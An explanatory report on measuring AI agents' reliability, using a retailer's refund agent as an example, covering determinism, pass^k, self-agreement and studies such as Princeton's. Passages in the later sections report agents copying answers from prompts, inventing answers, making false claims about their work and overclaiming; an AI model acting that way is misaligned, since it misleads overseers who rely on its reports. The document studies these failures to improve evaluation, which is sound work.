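Companies that sell access to their own models promise less. OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* offers only a "best effort" to repeat an answer when the seed is the same. Microsoft's *Reproducible output* says that some variation is "not uncommon" even with the same seed, and that longer answers generally vary more. The seed option may also be disappearing. In *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports that one of the company's interfaces marks the seed as deprecated and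 another doesn't have it.

Temperature zero isn't always available. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 reject any request that sets a temperature other than the default. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many models, ignores the temperature setting for Claude Sonnet 5, according to its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. An engineer who asks for temperature zero through OpenRouter may therefore wrongly think it is in effect.

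### Updates and hidden defaults

Two runs can look identical because the retailer's code hasn't changed, even though the model or its servers have. OpenAI returns an identifier called a system fingerprint with each answer, which changes when the company alters the numerical configuration of its servers, perhaps a few times a year. The retailer should store this fingerprint with the model version. It should also request a fixed version of the model, not a name such as "latest" that can later refer to a different one. Anthropic's *All models* states that versions with the same date in their names are identical on every platform.

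Users can also suspect an update that never happened. In 2024, some complained that Claude 3 had got worse. Anthropic's Jason Clinton replied, in a comment quoted by the software developer and AI blogger Willison, that the model file, the software and the temperature were all the same as at launch. Rerunning a fixed set of cases every week gives better evidence of a change than customers' impressions do.

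Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, have further settings that a request can leave out. If a request doesn't mention thinking, Claude Opus 4.8 answers without it and Opus 5 thinks first. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* also lists a change in the default effort, which controls how much the model thinks, from high to medium. A retailer that changes only the model's name therefore also changes how long the agent thinks about each refund. Setting the effort explicitly doesn't fully solve this, because Opus 5.5 tends to think more than Opus 5 at the same setting.

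### The agent's surroundings

Even if the model always gives the same answer to the same input, runs can differ because the agent's input depends on what its tools return. Suppose the harness waits up to 30 seconds for the payment system to confirm a refund. In most runs the system responds in two seconds, but in one it takes 40, and the agent gets an error message instead of a confirmation. The agent might try again and issue the refund twice, or tell the customer that the refund failed when it went through.

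The data can also change between runs. A delivery company's web page may show "in transit" in the morning and "delivered" in the afternoon. If the agent pays a refund in the first run of a test case and nobody resets the database, it will find that refund on the account in the second run and correctly refuse another. The correct answer can also change with the date. A purchase made on 1 September is inside a 30-day return window on 20 September but outside it on 5 October, so a test case with a fixed expected answer will eventually count a correct decision as a failure.

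If another language model plays the customer, its answers vary too. The customer might mention a broken seal in one conversation and leave it out of the next. Agents can also interfere with each other. Two copies of the refund agent may receive the same claim, one by email and one by chat. If both check the claim before either has paid it, both will pay. A test that runs one case at a time can't reveal this fault.

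To find out how much variation comes from the model, the retailer can reset the database, fix the clock and replay recorded tool responses. Replaying works only until the agent makes a call that isn't in the recording. An approval test should keep some of the variation in the environment, because customers will encounter slow payment systems and changing web pages. If the payment system times out in 1% of production requests but never in the test, the measured failure rate leaves out every mistake that a timeout causes.

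### How a small difference grows

The more steps an agent takes, the more chances two runs have to diverge. If they have a 2% chance of diverging at each step, the chance that they are still identical after 40 steps is $0.98^{40}$, or 45%. Runs that diverge can still reach the same decision, so whether the agent recovers from a mistake matters more than whether its runs stay identical.

Suppose an agent that is on the right track has a probability $e$ of leaving it at each step, and one that is off the track has a probability $r$ of getting back. The chance that it is off the track after $n$ steps is

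$$\frac{e}{e+r}\left[1-(1-e-r)^n\right].$$

With $e$ = 1% and no recovery, an agent is off track 18% of the time after 20 steps and 63% of the time after 100. If it has a 20% chance per step of noticing and correcting the mistake, the figure stays below 5% no matter how long the run is. Real steps aren't all alike, but the formula shows why it helps for the agent to check its work. An agent issuing a refund has to check before it pays, because it may not be able to get the money back.

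### Separating the causes in computer-use agents

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues tried to separate these causes experimentally in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), using agents that operate a desktop computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. One agent, using GPT-5, solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts but only about 36% in all ten.

For the main experiments, they ran each of 361 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, three times. They then changed one condition and ran the tasks again. McNemar's test compares the number of tasks that became reliable, $b$, with the number that stopped being reliable, $c$, where reliable means that all three runs succeeded:

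$$\chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}.$$

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. A net gain of 20 tasks is therefore significant if no more than 104 tasks changed status. A second test, Wilcoxon's signed-rank test, also counts smaller changes, such as from one success in three to two. These are the shares of tasks on which all three runs succeeded:

| Change | Agent's model | Before | After | Significant in McNemar's test |
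|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature zero and batch-invariant kernels | Qwen3-VL-8B | 22.2% | 16.6% | Yes |
| | OpenCUA | 12.5% | 18.0% | Yes |
| | UI-TARS-1.5 | 15.2% | 20.5% | Yes |
| Altered desktop | GPT-5 | 45.4% | 41.6% | No |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% | 55.7% | Yes |
| | Kimi K2.5 | 35.7% | 35.5% | No |
| Clearer instructions | GPT-5 | 45.4% | 57.6% | Yes |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% | 67.3% | Yes |
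| | Kimi K2.5 | 35.7% | 38.2% | No |
| Clearer instructions, then also plans from earlier runs | GPT-5 | 57.6% | 65.1% | Yes |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.3% | 66.2% | No |
| | Kimi K2.5 | 38.2% | 42.4% | No |

Deterministic decoding helped two of the three models and harmed the third. The experiment used smaller open models because GPT-5's interface requires temperature 1. Deterministic decoding also left most of the inconsistency in place. If the model and its surroundings were both deterministic, all three runs of a task would end the same way, so the share of successful runs would equal the share of tasks with three successes. The two shares differed by 10 to 11 percentage points with random sampling and still differed by 8 to 13 points with deterministic decoding. The remaining variation presumably came from the desktop, where a window that opens a moment later gives the agent a different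 screenshot.

The altered desktops had a different wallpaper, cursor size, dock position, icon style or time zone. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues call these changes cosmetic, but a time zone can affect any task that involves dates, such as a refund near its deadline.

Ambiguous instructions had a larger effect for GPT-5. One task was to "Make Times New Roman the default Font", which could mean in the open document or in all new ones. Clarifying such instructions raised the share of reliable tasks by 12 points. However, the rewriting drew on the grader's code, so part of the gain came from repairing bad test cases. One task asked for five addresses, but its faulty grader accepted only three. The new instructions asked for three, and the agent went from failing all three runs to passing all three.

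The plans also relied on information that a production agent wouldn't have. Another model compared earlier runs of the same task, knowing which had succeeded, and wrote advice for the next attempt. Claude became significantly less reliable after one round of this advice, though it recovered most of the loss in the second. Making the agent write a plan without that information and reuse it in every run gave no consistent improvement over ordinary sampling.

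Some of the significant results may be due to chance. The study makes 24 comparisons with two tests each, so two or three tests would be expected to reach the 5% level even if none of the changes had any effect.

### For and against forcing determinism

Determinism makes faults much easier to fix. If the agent wrongly refuses a refund once in 50 runs, an engineer may need dozens of attempts to see the mistake again, and can't easily tell whether a new instruction has fixed it. With deterministic inference and recorded tool responses, the mistake appears every time the engineer reruns the case. An auditor can also rerun a disputed decision and confirm that the recorded model and input produce it. But rerunning it a year later requires the same hardware and software, so the retailer still needs a full log of each run.

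Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues argue that determinism can make agents brittle because they become less able to adapt to small changes on the screen. Their results are mixed, since two of the three models became more reliable. A stronger objection is that determinism hides how close the agent was to a different decision. At temperature zero, an agent that gives "approve" a probability of 51% approves every time, as does one that gives it 99%.

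A fixed seed can also make an agent look more reliable than it is. If the seed and surroundings are both fixed, every run of a case repeats the first. The erratic Agent B then succeeds in all five runs on 90% of cases instead of 59%, but its failure rate is still 10%.

The guarantee applies only to identical inputs, which customers rarely send. A different greeting or a corrected spelling mistake changes the tokens, which can change the decision. A dishonest customer no longer gains by sending the same claim ten times, but can reword it each time. If each new wording acts like a fresh draw, the chance of a wrong approval is as high as before.

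The retailer can get most of the benefits of both approaches by using batch-invariant kernels with a normal temperature and a different recorded seed for each run. vLLM's example uses a temperature of 0.7 and a seed of 42. Engineers can then reproduce any failure from its seed, and testers can run a case with 20 seeds and in several wordings to see how often the decision changes.

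## Success on every one of k runs: the pass^k measure

Pass^k is the probability that an agent succeeds on all $k$ independent runs of the same task, averaged over tasks. An older measure, pass@k, counts a task as solved if at least one of the $k$ runs succeeds. If $s_i$ is the probability that the agent succeeds on task $i$, then

$$\text{pass}^k=\operatorname{E}[s_i^k],\qquad \text{pass@}k=\operatorname{E}[1-(1-s_i)^k].$$

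With one run, pass^k and pass@k both equal the ordinary success rate. With more runs, pass^k falls and pass@k rises, so an agent can look unreliable or impressive depending on which one its supplier reports. If an agent succeeds in 70% of runs on every task, its pass@5 (the chance that at least one of five runs succeeds) is 99.8%, and its pass^5 (the chance that all five succeed) is 17%.

Pass@k makes sense when there is a way to pick out a successful attempt. A programmer can have a model write five versions of a function and keep one that passes the tests. The retailer can't do that with refunds, because the customer receives the agent's first decision.

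### Estimating pass^k

Suppose an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs of one task, and the retailer wants to know its chance of succeeding four times out of four. With $c$ successes in $n$ runs, the unbiased estimate is

$$\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}=\frac{\binom{8}{4}}{\binom{10}{4}}=\frac{70}{210}=0.33.$$

There are 210 ways to choose four of the ten runs, and 70 of them contain only successes. Any four runs have a probability of $s^4$ of all succeeding, so this share equals $s^4$ on average. The retailer does the same for every task and averages the results. (For pass@k, the estimate is one minus the share of choices that contain only failures.)

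The shortcut $0.8^4$ gives 0.41, which is the chance of getting four successes when drawing four times from the ten recorded runs and putting each run back before the next draw. The same successful run can then count more than once, which makes the estimate too high on average. For example, if the agent's true success rate is 80%, the true pass^4 is 0.41. Over many tests of ten runs each, the unbiased formula averages 0.41 and the shortcut averages 0.47.

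The formula needs at least $k$ runs per task, and extra runs make the estimate more precise. For a task with an 80% success rate, the estimate of pass^4 has a standard deviation of 0.49 with four runs and 0.28 with ten. Many benchmarks run each task exactly $k$ times, so every task scores either 1 or 0.

### What the curve over k shows

Agents A and B both succeed in 90% of runs. Agent A fails every run of the same 10% of tasks and passes every run of the rest, so its pass^k is 0.90 for every $k$. Agent B has a 10% chance of failing on any task, independently in each run, so its pass^8 is $0.9^8$, or about 0.43.

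Agent B's curve is the lowest possible for an agent with that success rate. To see why, write $\bar s$ for the average success rate over tasks. For $k\ge1$ the function $s^k$ is convex, which means that its graph never drops below any of its tangents. The tangent at $\bar s$ gives

$$s_i^k\ \ge\ \bar s^{\,k}+k\,\bar s^{\,k-1}(s_i-\bar s).$$

Averaged over tasks, the last term is zero, so

$$\operatorname{E}[s_i^k]\ \ge\ \bar s^{\,k}.$$

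For a given average success rate, the lowest possible pass^k is that rate raised to the power $k$, by Jensen's inequality. The highest possible pass^k is the average success rate itself, because $s_i^k$ is never larger than $s_i$.

For $k$ = 2, the distance from the worst case is the variance across tasks:

$$\text{pass}^2-\bar s^{\,2}=\operatorname{Var}(s_i).$$

Dividing the between-task variance in success rates by $\bar s(1-\bar s)$ gives the intraclass correlation, so readers can calculate from a benchmark's pass^1 and pass^2 how its variance splits between tasks and runs.

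### τ-bench and its faults

Pass^k comes from τ-bench, a 2024 test of customer-service agents. A language model plays a customer who wants, for example, to return an order or change a flight, and the agent handles the request using the company's tools and following its policy. The first release had 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*. The grader compares the database at the end of the conversation with the state it should be in.

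GPT-4o, one of the strongest models at the time, succeeded in about 61% of single runs on retail tasks, but its pass^8 was about 25%. That is still far above 2%, the lowest pass^8 possible with a 61% success rate, so GPT-4o must have succeeded nearly every time on some tasks and rarely on others.

An early leaderboard in the *τ-bench* code repository lists GPT-4o's pass^k on the airline tasks as 0.420 for one run, 0.273 for two, 0.220 for three and 0.200 for four. Dividing each value by the one before it gives the chance that the next run succeeds if all earlier runs of that task did. This chance rises from 42% for the first run to 65%, 81% and 91% for the next three, because a task that GPT-4o has already solved three times is probably an easy one for it. For Agent B, the chance would stay at 90%. The first two pass^k values give an intraclass correlation of about 0.40.

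Faults in the benchmark may have caused some of the failures. *Benchmark*, a page on Princeton University's agent leaderboard, lists known faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, such as wrong answer keys, contradictory policies and ambiguous descriptions. A wrong answer key can make a correct agent fail every time, and an ambiguous description can make a good agent look erratic. Agents can still pass some faulty tasks, since the highest success rate listed on that page is 58.8% and the 26 sound tasks could contribute at most 52%. A second *Benchmark* page covers only the sound tasks, which now supply the leaderboard's main results. According to *TAU-bench Airline*, Princeton also removed one agent design's results in December 2025 because the design's worked examples included tasks from the test.

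The benchmark has had two successors, τ²-bench in June 2025 and τ³-bench in March 2026, according to Barres, one of the developers. τ²-bench fixed faults in the code and added a telecom domain in which the customer also uses tools. τ³-bench corrected tasks and added voice conversations and a banking domain. Harbor's *sierra-research/tau3-bench* (2026) lists 375 tasks in four domains.

Models have improved too. *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports success in 79.5% of runs on the airline tasks without faults. This figure isn't directly comparable with GPT-4o's 42%, which includes the faulty tasks. It also doesn't determine pass^8, which could be anywhere from 16% to 79.5%.

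### Single runs and repeated runs in 2026

CAR-bench tests assistants for drivers. The agent has 58 connected tools and must follow 19 policies, according to *Policy as Code* (2026). The 254 public tasks include ordinary requests, requests that need clarification, and tasks that test whether the agent recognises its limits. The main score is pass^3. *TRACE* (2026) gives the formula, which averages the scores for the three types of task with equal weight.

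On the leaderboard of CAR-bench, Claude Opus 4.6 scores 0.67 on one run and 0.58 on all three. GPT-5.2 is slightly ahead on one run, with 0.68, but behind on three, with 0.53. Even if the leaderboard uses all 254 tasks, each three-run score has a standard error of about three points, so the change of order could be luck. (The column heading says "Pass@1", but the notes describe a task solved in at least one trial, which would be pass@3.)

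Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, provide a clearer case. They took public results for five agents on the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has agents work through a computer's command line. Each agent had five runs per task, and the first counted as the recorded result. Their counts imply these scores, after leaving out runs that failed for technical reasons:

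| Agent's model | Tasks passed on the recorded run | Tasks passed on every run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47 (71%) | 34 (52%) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 43 (65%) | 22 (33%) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 37 (56%) | 26 (39%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 34 (52%) | 22 (33%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19 (29%) | 8 (12%) |

The agent with Fable 5.1 passed nine more tasks than the one with Opus 5 on the recorded run, but each passed 22 tasks on every run. The submissions used different software around the model, so the differences in results don't necessarily come from the models.

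### Unable or inconsistent

A low pass^k can mean that an agent is erratic or that it can't do the work at all. The number of successes per task shows which. Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *ORAgentBench*, gave agents 107 planning problems, such as routing lorries or scheduling staff. The agents had to write and run a program, and a hidden checker tested whether the resulting plan was feasible and good enough. An agent using DeepSeek V4 Pro attempted every task three times:

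| Difficulty | Tasks | Solved three times | Solved twice | Solved once | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 32 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 14 |
| Medium | 41 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 23 |
| Hard | 34 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 23 |
| All | 107 | 14 | 12 | 21 | 60 |

Li and colleagues report the averages and the totals for pass@3 and pass^3, and the other columns can be calculated from these. The agent solved an average of 29 tasks per run, or 27%. Its pass@3 was 44% and its pass^3 was 13%. Li and colleagues call the variation between runs modest, which is fair for the average score, but the set of tasks the agent solved changed a lot. Of the 11 hard tasks it solved at all, it solved nine only once.

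*DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent abandons or redirects an analysis when an earlier check shows that the data can't support it. The study ran 13 agents three times on each of 97 industrial tasks, such as one in which the measuring instrument turns out to be unreliable. Agents solved 23% to 37% of the tasks at least once (pass@3) and 10% to 29% all three times (pass^3). The paper correctly concludes that single-run scores hide frequent mistakes, but most of the mistakes were consistent, since every agent failed all three attempts on at least 63% of the tasks. On the 18 tasks that required a detour, 11 of the 13 agents didn't solve any task all three times, and the best agent did so on two.

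An agent that mostly fails on the same tasks each time needs a different remedy from an erratic one. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) adds checks to a CAR-bench agent that uses Claude Opus 4.8, to catch mistakes before they reach the driver. On 30 hidden tasks, pass@3 was 80.0%, a gain of 13.3 points over the baseline, and pass^3 was 53.3%, a gain of 3.3 points. The paper's explanation is that the checks improve a good attempt but don't make the three attempts more alike. That may be so, but the gains amount to four tasks and one task, and a rerun could easily reverse a difference of one task.

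### Two campaigns that disagreed

Sediqin and colleagues also tested agents on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks. An agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran 87 of the tasks five times each. It passed 19.3% of individual runs and passed all five runs on 13.8% of tasks. With a 19.3% success rate, the share of tasks passed on all five runs could have been as low as 0.03%, so this agent is much closer to Agent A than to Agent B. Its intraclass correlation was 0.78. Still, it passed all five runs on only 12 of the 24 tasks that it passed at least once.

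They then repeated 50 of the 87 tasks five more times with the same configuration and counted the tasks whose scores fell into more than one of three bands (pass, partial credit and fail). In the first campaign, 25.3% of the 87 tasks did, so a random draw of 50 should contain about 13 such tasks. The second campaign had 23, or 46.0%. If the true rate were 25.3%, a result that high would occur in far fewer than 1% of samples. The true rate could be somewhat higher, but luck is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Something may have differed between the campaigns, such as server load or a tool's behaviour.

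Pass^k assumes that the runs are independent and take place under the conditions that matter to the user. Five runs on one afternoon share the same server load and software versions, so they may all succeed even if the agent would fail next week. The retailer should spread its runs over several days and times of day.

Repeated success doesn't guarantee sound work either, since an agent that finds the answer in the prompt can copy it on every run. Sediqin and colleagues examined 84 recorded passes, across five agents, on tasks that they repeated five times. For 64 of the passes, all five repeats scored in the same band, although in one of these cases all five scored zero after the recorded run had passed. Only 19 of the 84 had repeats in one band and also met checks that the grader gave the same verdict again, that the agent had derived its answer rather than copied or invented it, and that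 it hadn't made a serious false claim about its work.

### Who needs k successes

Pass^k matters when the same task comes up $k$ times. A company whose agent prepares the same report every night needs a high pass^k, but a retailer whose customers send different requests mainly needs a low failure rate. Agents A and B have the same failure rate, even though their pass^8 scores are 90% and 43%.

Resubmitted claims are the exception, because the agent has to refuse a dishonest one every time. The retailer can measure this with pass^k, using only test cases that require a refusal.

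The user should therefore choose $k$ to match the number of times a task will recur. If the retailer allows three submissions per claim, $k$ is 3. A report that runs every night for a month needs $k$ = 30. Benchmarks often use three because runs are expensive, and the result can't easily stand in for a larger number. Applying Jensen's inequality to $s_i^3$ gives

$$\text{pass}^{20}\ \ge\ (\text{pass}^3)^{20/3}.$$

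Claude Opus 4.6 has a pass^3 of 0.58 on CAR-bench, which is compatible with a pass^20 anywhere from 0.03 to 0.58. A driver who makes the same request on 20 working days can therefore learn little from the pass^3 about how likely the agent is to succeed all 20 times.

A large $k$ also magnifies the effect of faults in the test. If the grader wrongly fails 1% of correct runs at random, a perfect agent has a pass^8 of about 92%. The same happens if the simulated customer gives the agent false information in 1% of conversations.

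### Fifty tasks and rare failures

The precision of pass^k depends mainly on the number of tasks. If each task gets exactly $k$ runs, it counts as one success or one failure, so the retailer can use the binomial intervals with the number of tasks as $n$. The CAR-bench agent's 53.3% came from 16 successes in 30 tasks, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of 36% to 70%. The interval is wider still if the tasks are related. Peng and colleagues calculate their intervals by resampling whole cases because their 97 tasks come from only 15 industrial cases.

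Suppose the refund agent succeeds on all eight runs of all 50 test cases, or 400 runs in total. Its measured pass^8 is 100%. If the cases are a random sample, the 95% lower bound on pass^8 is 94.2%. The upper bound on the failure rate is 5.8%, almost six times the target, because the agent might fail every time on kinds of requests the sample missed.

The 400 runs are much better at detecting erratic behaviour. An agent that fails at random in 1% of runs has a 1.8% chance of a perfect score, compared with 61% for one that always fails on the same 1% of requests.

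The retailer would need 299 tasks with eight successful runs each, or 2,392 runs, to show with 95% confidence that pass^8 is above 99%. An agent that fails at random in 0.1% of runs would pass that test 9% of the time, compared with 74% for the ordinary zero-failure test, which runs each case once.

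## Whether an agent repeats its own decisions

Two customers who return the same jacket for the same reason should get the same answer. If the refund agent pays one and refuses the other, it has made at least one mistake, and the refused customer can complain of unequal treatment. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline's agent that approves a refund request in three of five attempts and denies it in the other two, which could damage the airline's reputation and expose it to legal claims.

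Self-agreement is how often an agent reaches the same decision when it runs again on the same input. Unlike pass^k, it doesn't depend on whether the decision is right, so nobody has to grade the runs.

### Four measures

The most direct measure compares every pair of runs. If $n_d$ of $m$ runs end in decision $d$, the pairwise self-agreement is

$$A=\frac{\sum_d n_d(n_d-1)}{m(m-1)}.$$

If an agent approves a case in nine of ten runs and refuses it in one, the share of pairs of runs that agree is (9 × 8 + 1 × 0)/(10 × 9), or 0.80. This estimates the chance that two customers with this same case get the same decision.

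The majority share is the proportion of runs that end in the most common decision. Entropy is $-\sum_d q_d\log_2 q_d$, where $q_d$ is the share of runs with decision $d$. It is zero when all runs agree and rises as the decisions spread out.

| Ten runs of one case | Pairwise self-agreement | Majority share | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 approvals | 1.00 | 100% | 0 bits |
| 9 approvals, 1 refusal | 0.80 | 90% | 0.47 bits |
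| 5 approvals, 5 refusals | 0.44 | 50% | 1.00 bits |
| 5 approvals, 3 refusals, 2 passed to a clerk | 0.31 | 50% | 1.49 bits |

The majority share is easy to explain, but it doesn't distinguish the last two rows. It also looks high when there are few runs. An agent that decides by coin flip averages a majority share of 69% over five runs. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) applies this measure to a grader, Claude Opus 4.8, which judged 774 runs eight times each. All eight verdicts agreed for 91.1% of the runs, and the average majority share was 97.7%.

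Chance-corrected agreement allows for the fact that some decisions are much more common than others. Suppose an agent ignores the requests and approves a random 95% of them. Two runs of the same case still agree 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of the time. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance, $P_e$, from the observed agreement, $P_o$:

$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}.$$

For this agent, kappa is zero. *Large language models for late-life depression* reports raw agreement and kappa for whether two answers to the same question were clinically acceptable. ChatGPT had a raw agreement of 90% and a kappa of 0.71, while Doubao had 73% and 0.44. With only 30 pairs of answers per model, the 95% interval for ChatGPT's kappa runs from 0.30 to 1.00.

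The retailer should use pairwise agreement to measure how often customers with the same case get the same decision. Kappa helps it check whether agreement is high only because the agent approves nearly everything.

### What a few repeats can prove

Five identical decisions are weak evidence that the agent will always decide the case that way. By the exact bound for a test with no failures, $1-0.05^{1/n}$, five approvals rule out, with 95% confidence, only a chance of refusal above about 45%. Ten approvals lower that limit to 26%. Both limits assume the retailer said beforehand that it was testing for approval. Otherwise it would have counted five refusals as agreement too, and an agent that approves half the time at random gives five identical decisions 6.25% of the time, which is more than the 5% that 95% confidence allows.

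Two runs per case are enough to measure how often the agent repeats its decisions on average, provided there are many cases. If 299 randomly drawn requests each get the same decision twice, the retailer can say with 95% confidence that the agent's two decisions would differ on less than 1% of requests run twice.

Disagreement also gives information about the failure rate. The policy allows only one right decision per request, so whenever two runs disagree, one of them is wrong. An agent that fails on 1% of runs can disagree with itself on at most 2 × 0.01 × 0.99, or 1.98%, of pairs. If 30 of 1,000 pairs disagree, the retailer can conclude with 95% confidence, without having a clerk grade any decisions, that the agent fails more often than its 1% target.

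Perfect self-agreement doesn't show that an agent's decisions are correct. Agent A has perfect self-agreement because it always fails on the same 10% of tasks. Similarly, an agent that refuses every damaged item because it has misread the policy treats all those customers consistently but wrongly.

### The Princeton study

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University, measures consistency across 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Their agents attempted the 165 tasks of GAIA and the 26 airline tasks of τ-bench that have no known faults. They ran each task five times, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it. The study groups its twelve measures into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

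Outcome consistency is the average over $T$ tasks of a score based on the measured success rate $\hat p_t$ of each task:

$$C_{\text{out}}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat p_t-1)^2.$$

A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if they split four to one, and 0.04 if they split three to two. The measure uses only whether each run succeeds, so an agent that gives five different wrong answers counts as perfectly consistent. For refunds, where only two decisions are possible, the measure is a rescaled form of self-agreement.

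The scale should run from 0 for a coin flip to 1, but five runs rarely split evenly. If the true success rate is $p$, the average score from $K$ runs is

$$(2p-1)^2+\frac{4p(1-p)}{K}.$$

With $p$ = 0.5 and $K$ = 5, the bias is 0.2. A reader can remove it from a published five-run score $C$ by calculating $(5C-1)/4$, which turns 0.2 into 0 and leaves 1 unchanged.

An earlier version of the formula had a different problem. It gave zero to every task whose runs weren't unanimous, according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's online dashboard. The preprint's scores of 30% to 75%, which Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan reported in *New Paper*, therefore aren't comparable with the current ones.

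Two measures compare the paths an agent takes in different runs. The first compares the share of actions that are of each type. The second compares the order of the actions. It counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other, divides by the length of the longer one, and subtracts the result from 1. Suppose the refund agent looks up the order, reads the policy and pays in one run, but reads the policy before looking up the order in the next. The first measure gives 1 because each type of action makes up the same share of both runs. The second gives 0.33 because turning one three-action sequence into the other takes two edits.

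Resource consistency covers cost, time and the number of calls to the model or tools. The score is $e^{-x}$, where $x$ is the standard deviation across runs divided by the mean, averaged over the resources. If every resource has a standard deviation of half its mean, the score is 0.61. The overall consistency score gives equal weight to outcomes, paths and resources.

### What Princeton found

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only a little. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. On the dashboard, outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87, or about 0.44 to 0.84 after correcting for the bias from using only five runs.

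The agents mostly chose similar actions but varied the order. They scored 0.77 to 0.90 for the mix of actions and 0.58 to 0.78 for the sequence. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) found a different pattern in agents that call a series of tools. They usually picked the same tools in the same order, with an average score of 0.87, but the details they passed to the tools were less consistent, at 0.69. When an agent issues a refund, changing the amount matters, though changing the order of lookups may not. Ambiguous instructions lowered the consistency of the details passed to tools by 28%.

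Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more. But some of the smaller models' consistency may be consistent failure, since an agent that nearly always fails can't score very low on outcome consistency. The agent with the lowest accuracy on the dashboard, 16.7%, has the fifth-highest outcome consistency, 0.80.

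The dashboard lists the same 15 models as the final paper. The newest are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, so the dashboard can't show whether later models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are more consistent.

### Objections to the measures

The researchers acknowledge that the formulas and weights are choices. They say they chose the measures before running the experiments so that they couldn't pick ones that supported their view. The weights still affect the ranking, so a buyer should look at the separate scores. For example, the most accurate agent, at 80.0%, comes second on outcome consistency but does less well on overall consistency because its paths and costs vary more.

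The evidence also covers only two benchmarks, with one agent design for each. With 26 tasks, the outcome score drops by almost four points if a single task goes from five successes to a three-to-two split. Rabanser and colleagues plan to test other designs, including Claude Code and OpenAI Codex. They also warn that temperature zero may make agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy.

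Varied paths may be harmless or even useful, since an agent that can take several routes can get around an obstacle. The researchers reply that users can leave path consistency out of the score when they value flexibility. The retailer could do that for lookups, but it should require the agent to check the policy every time before it pays.

Another objection is that capable enough agents will be consistent anyway. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect accuracy but say that current agents are far from it. On their dashboard, agents with similar accuracy differ in consistency. Three agents with accuracies between 50% and 53% have outcome consistencies of 0.55, 0.67 and 0.73. The objection is stronger for the refund agent, because at a failure rate of 1% outcome consistency can't be below 0.96. For high-stakes autonomous work, the researchers think accuracy must reach 99.9% to 99.999%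 before consistency stops mattering. They also concede that reliability may not be improving slowly in absolute terms, even though it lags behind accuracy, since a straight-line projection reaches perfect reliability in three years. They don't expect progress to follow a straight line, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

### Repeated decisions in law and medicine

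*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 on 500 questions, drawn from real cases, about which party should win. Even at temperature zero, all three models sometimes named a different winner when given exactly the same question again. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured how much temperature zero helps when models grade other models' answers. Setting the temperature to zero cut the rate at which verdicts flipped between repeats from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

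Medical studies have found fairly high agreement, though mostly with two or three runs per case. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six models assessed 50 invented patients three times each. All three runs agreed on 78% to 96% of the patients, depending on the model. Pairwise agreement can be higher, because when one run differs, the other two can still agree. For the model with 78%, it would be about 85% if no patient got three different answers.

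*Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models* shows that models can give consistent recommendations across runs and still differ from one another. On 60 ethical dilemmas, the share with the same recommendation in all three runs ranged from 85% for DeepSeek-R1 to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the much smaller Llama-3-8B. Two different models gave the same recommendation only 79% of the time, with a kappa of 0.55. A retailer that changes its model may therefore start treating customers differently, even if the old and new agents each repeat their own decisions perfectly.

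### The same case in other words

Two customers rarely send identical text. Suppose the agent always approves a valid claim in nine of ten common wordings and always refuses it in the tenth. Rerunning any one message always gives the same decision, but two customers who each pick one of the ten wordings at random get the same decision only 82% of the time.

Kunievsky and Evans (2025), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, separate these effects by splitting the variance of a model's answers into three parts. Applied to refunds, with $v$ equal to 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, the split is

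$$\operatorname{Var}(v)=\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(\operatorname{E}[v\mid\text{case}])}_{\text{between cases}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{E}[\operatorname{Var}(\operatorname{E}[v\mid\text{wording}]\mid\text{case})]}_{\text{between wordings}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{E}[\operatorname{Var}(v\mid\text{wording})]}_{\text{between runs}}.$$

The first part of the variance should be large, because valid and invalid claims call for different decisions, and the other two parts should be close to zero. Each prompt was translated through a series of languages and back into English to get different wordings with the same meaning. Among five Llama and Gemma models, the larger ones typically had a greater share of their variance in the first part, but the improvement was uneven and often modest.

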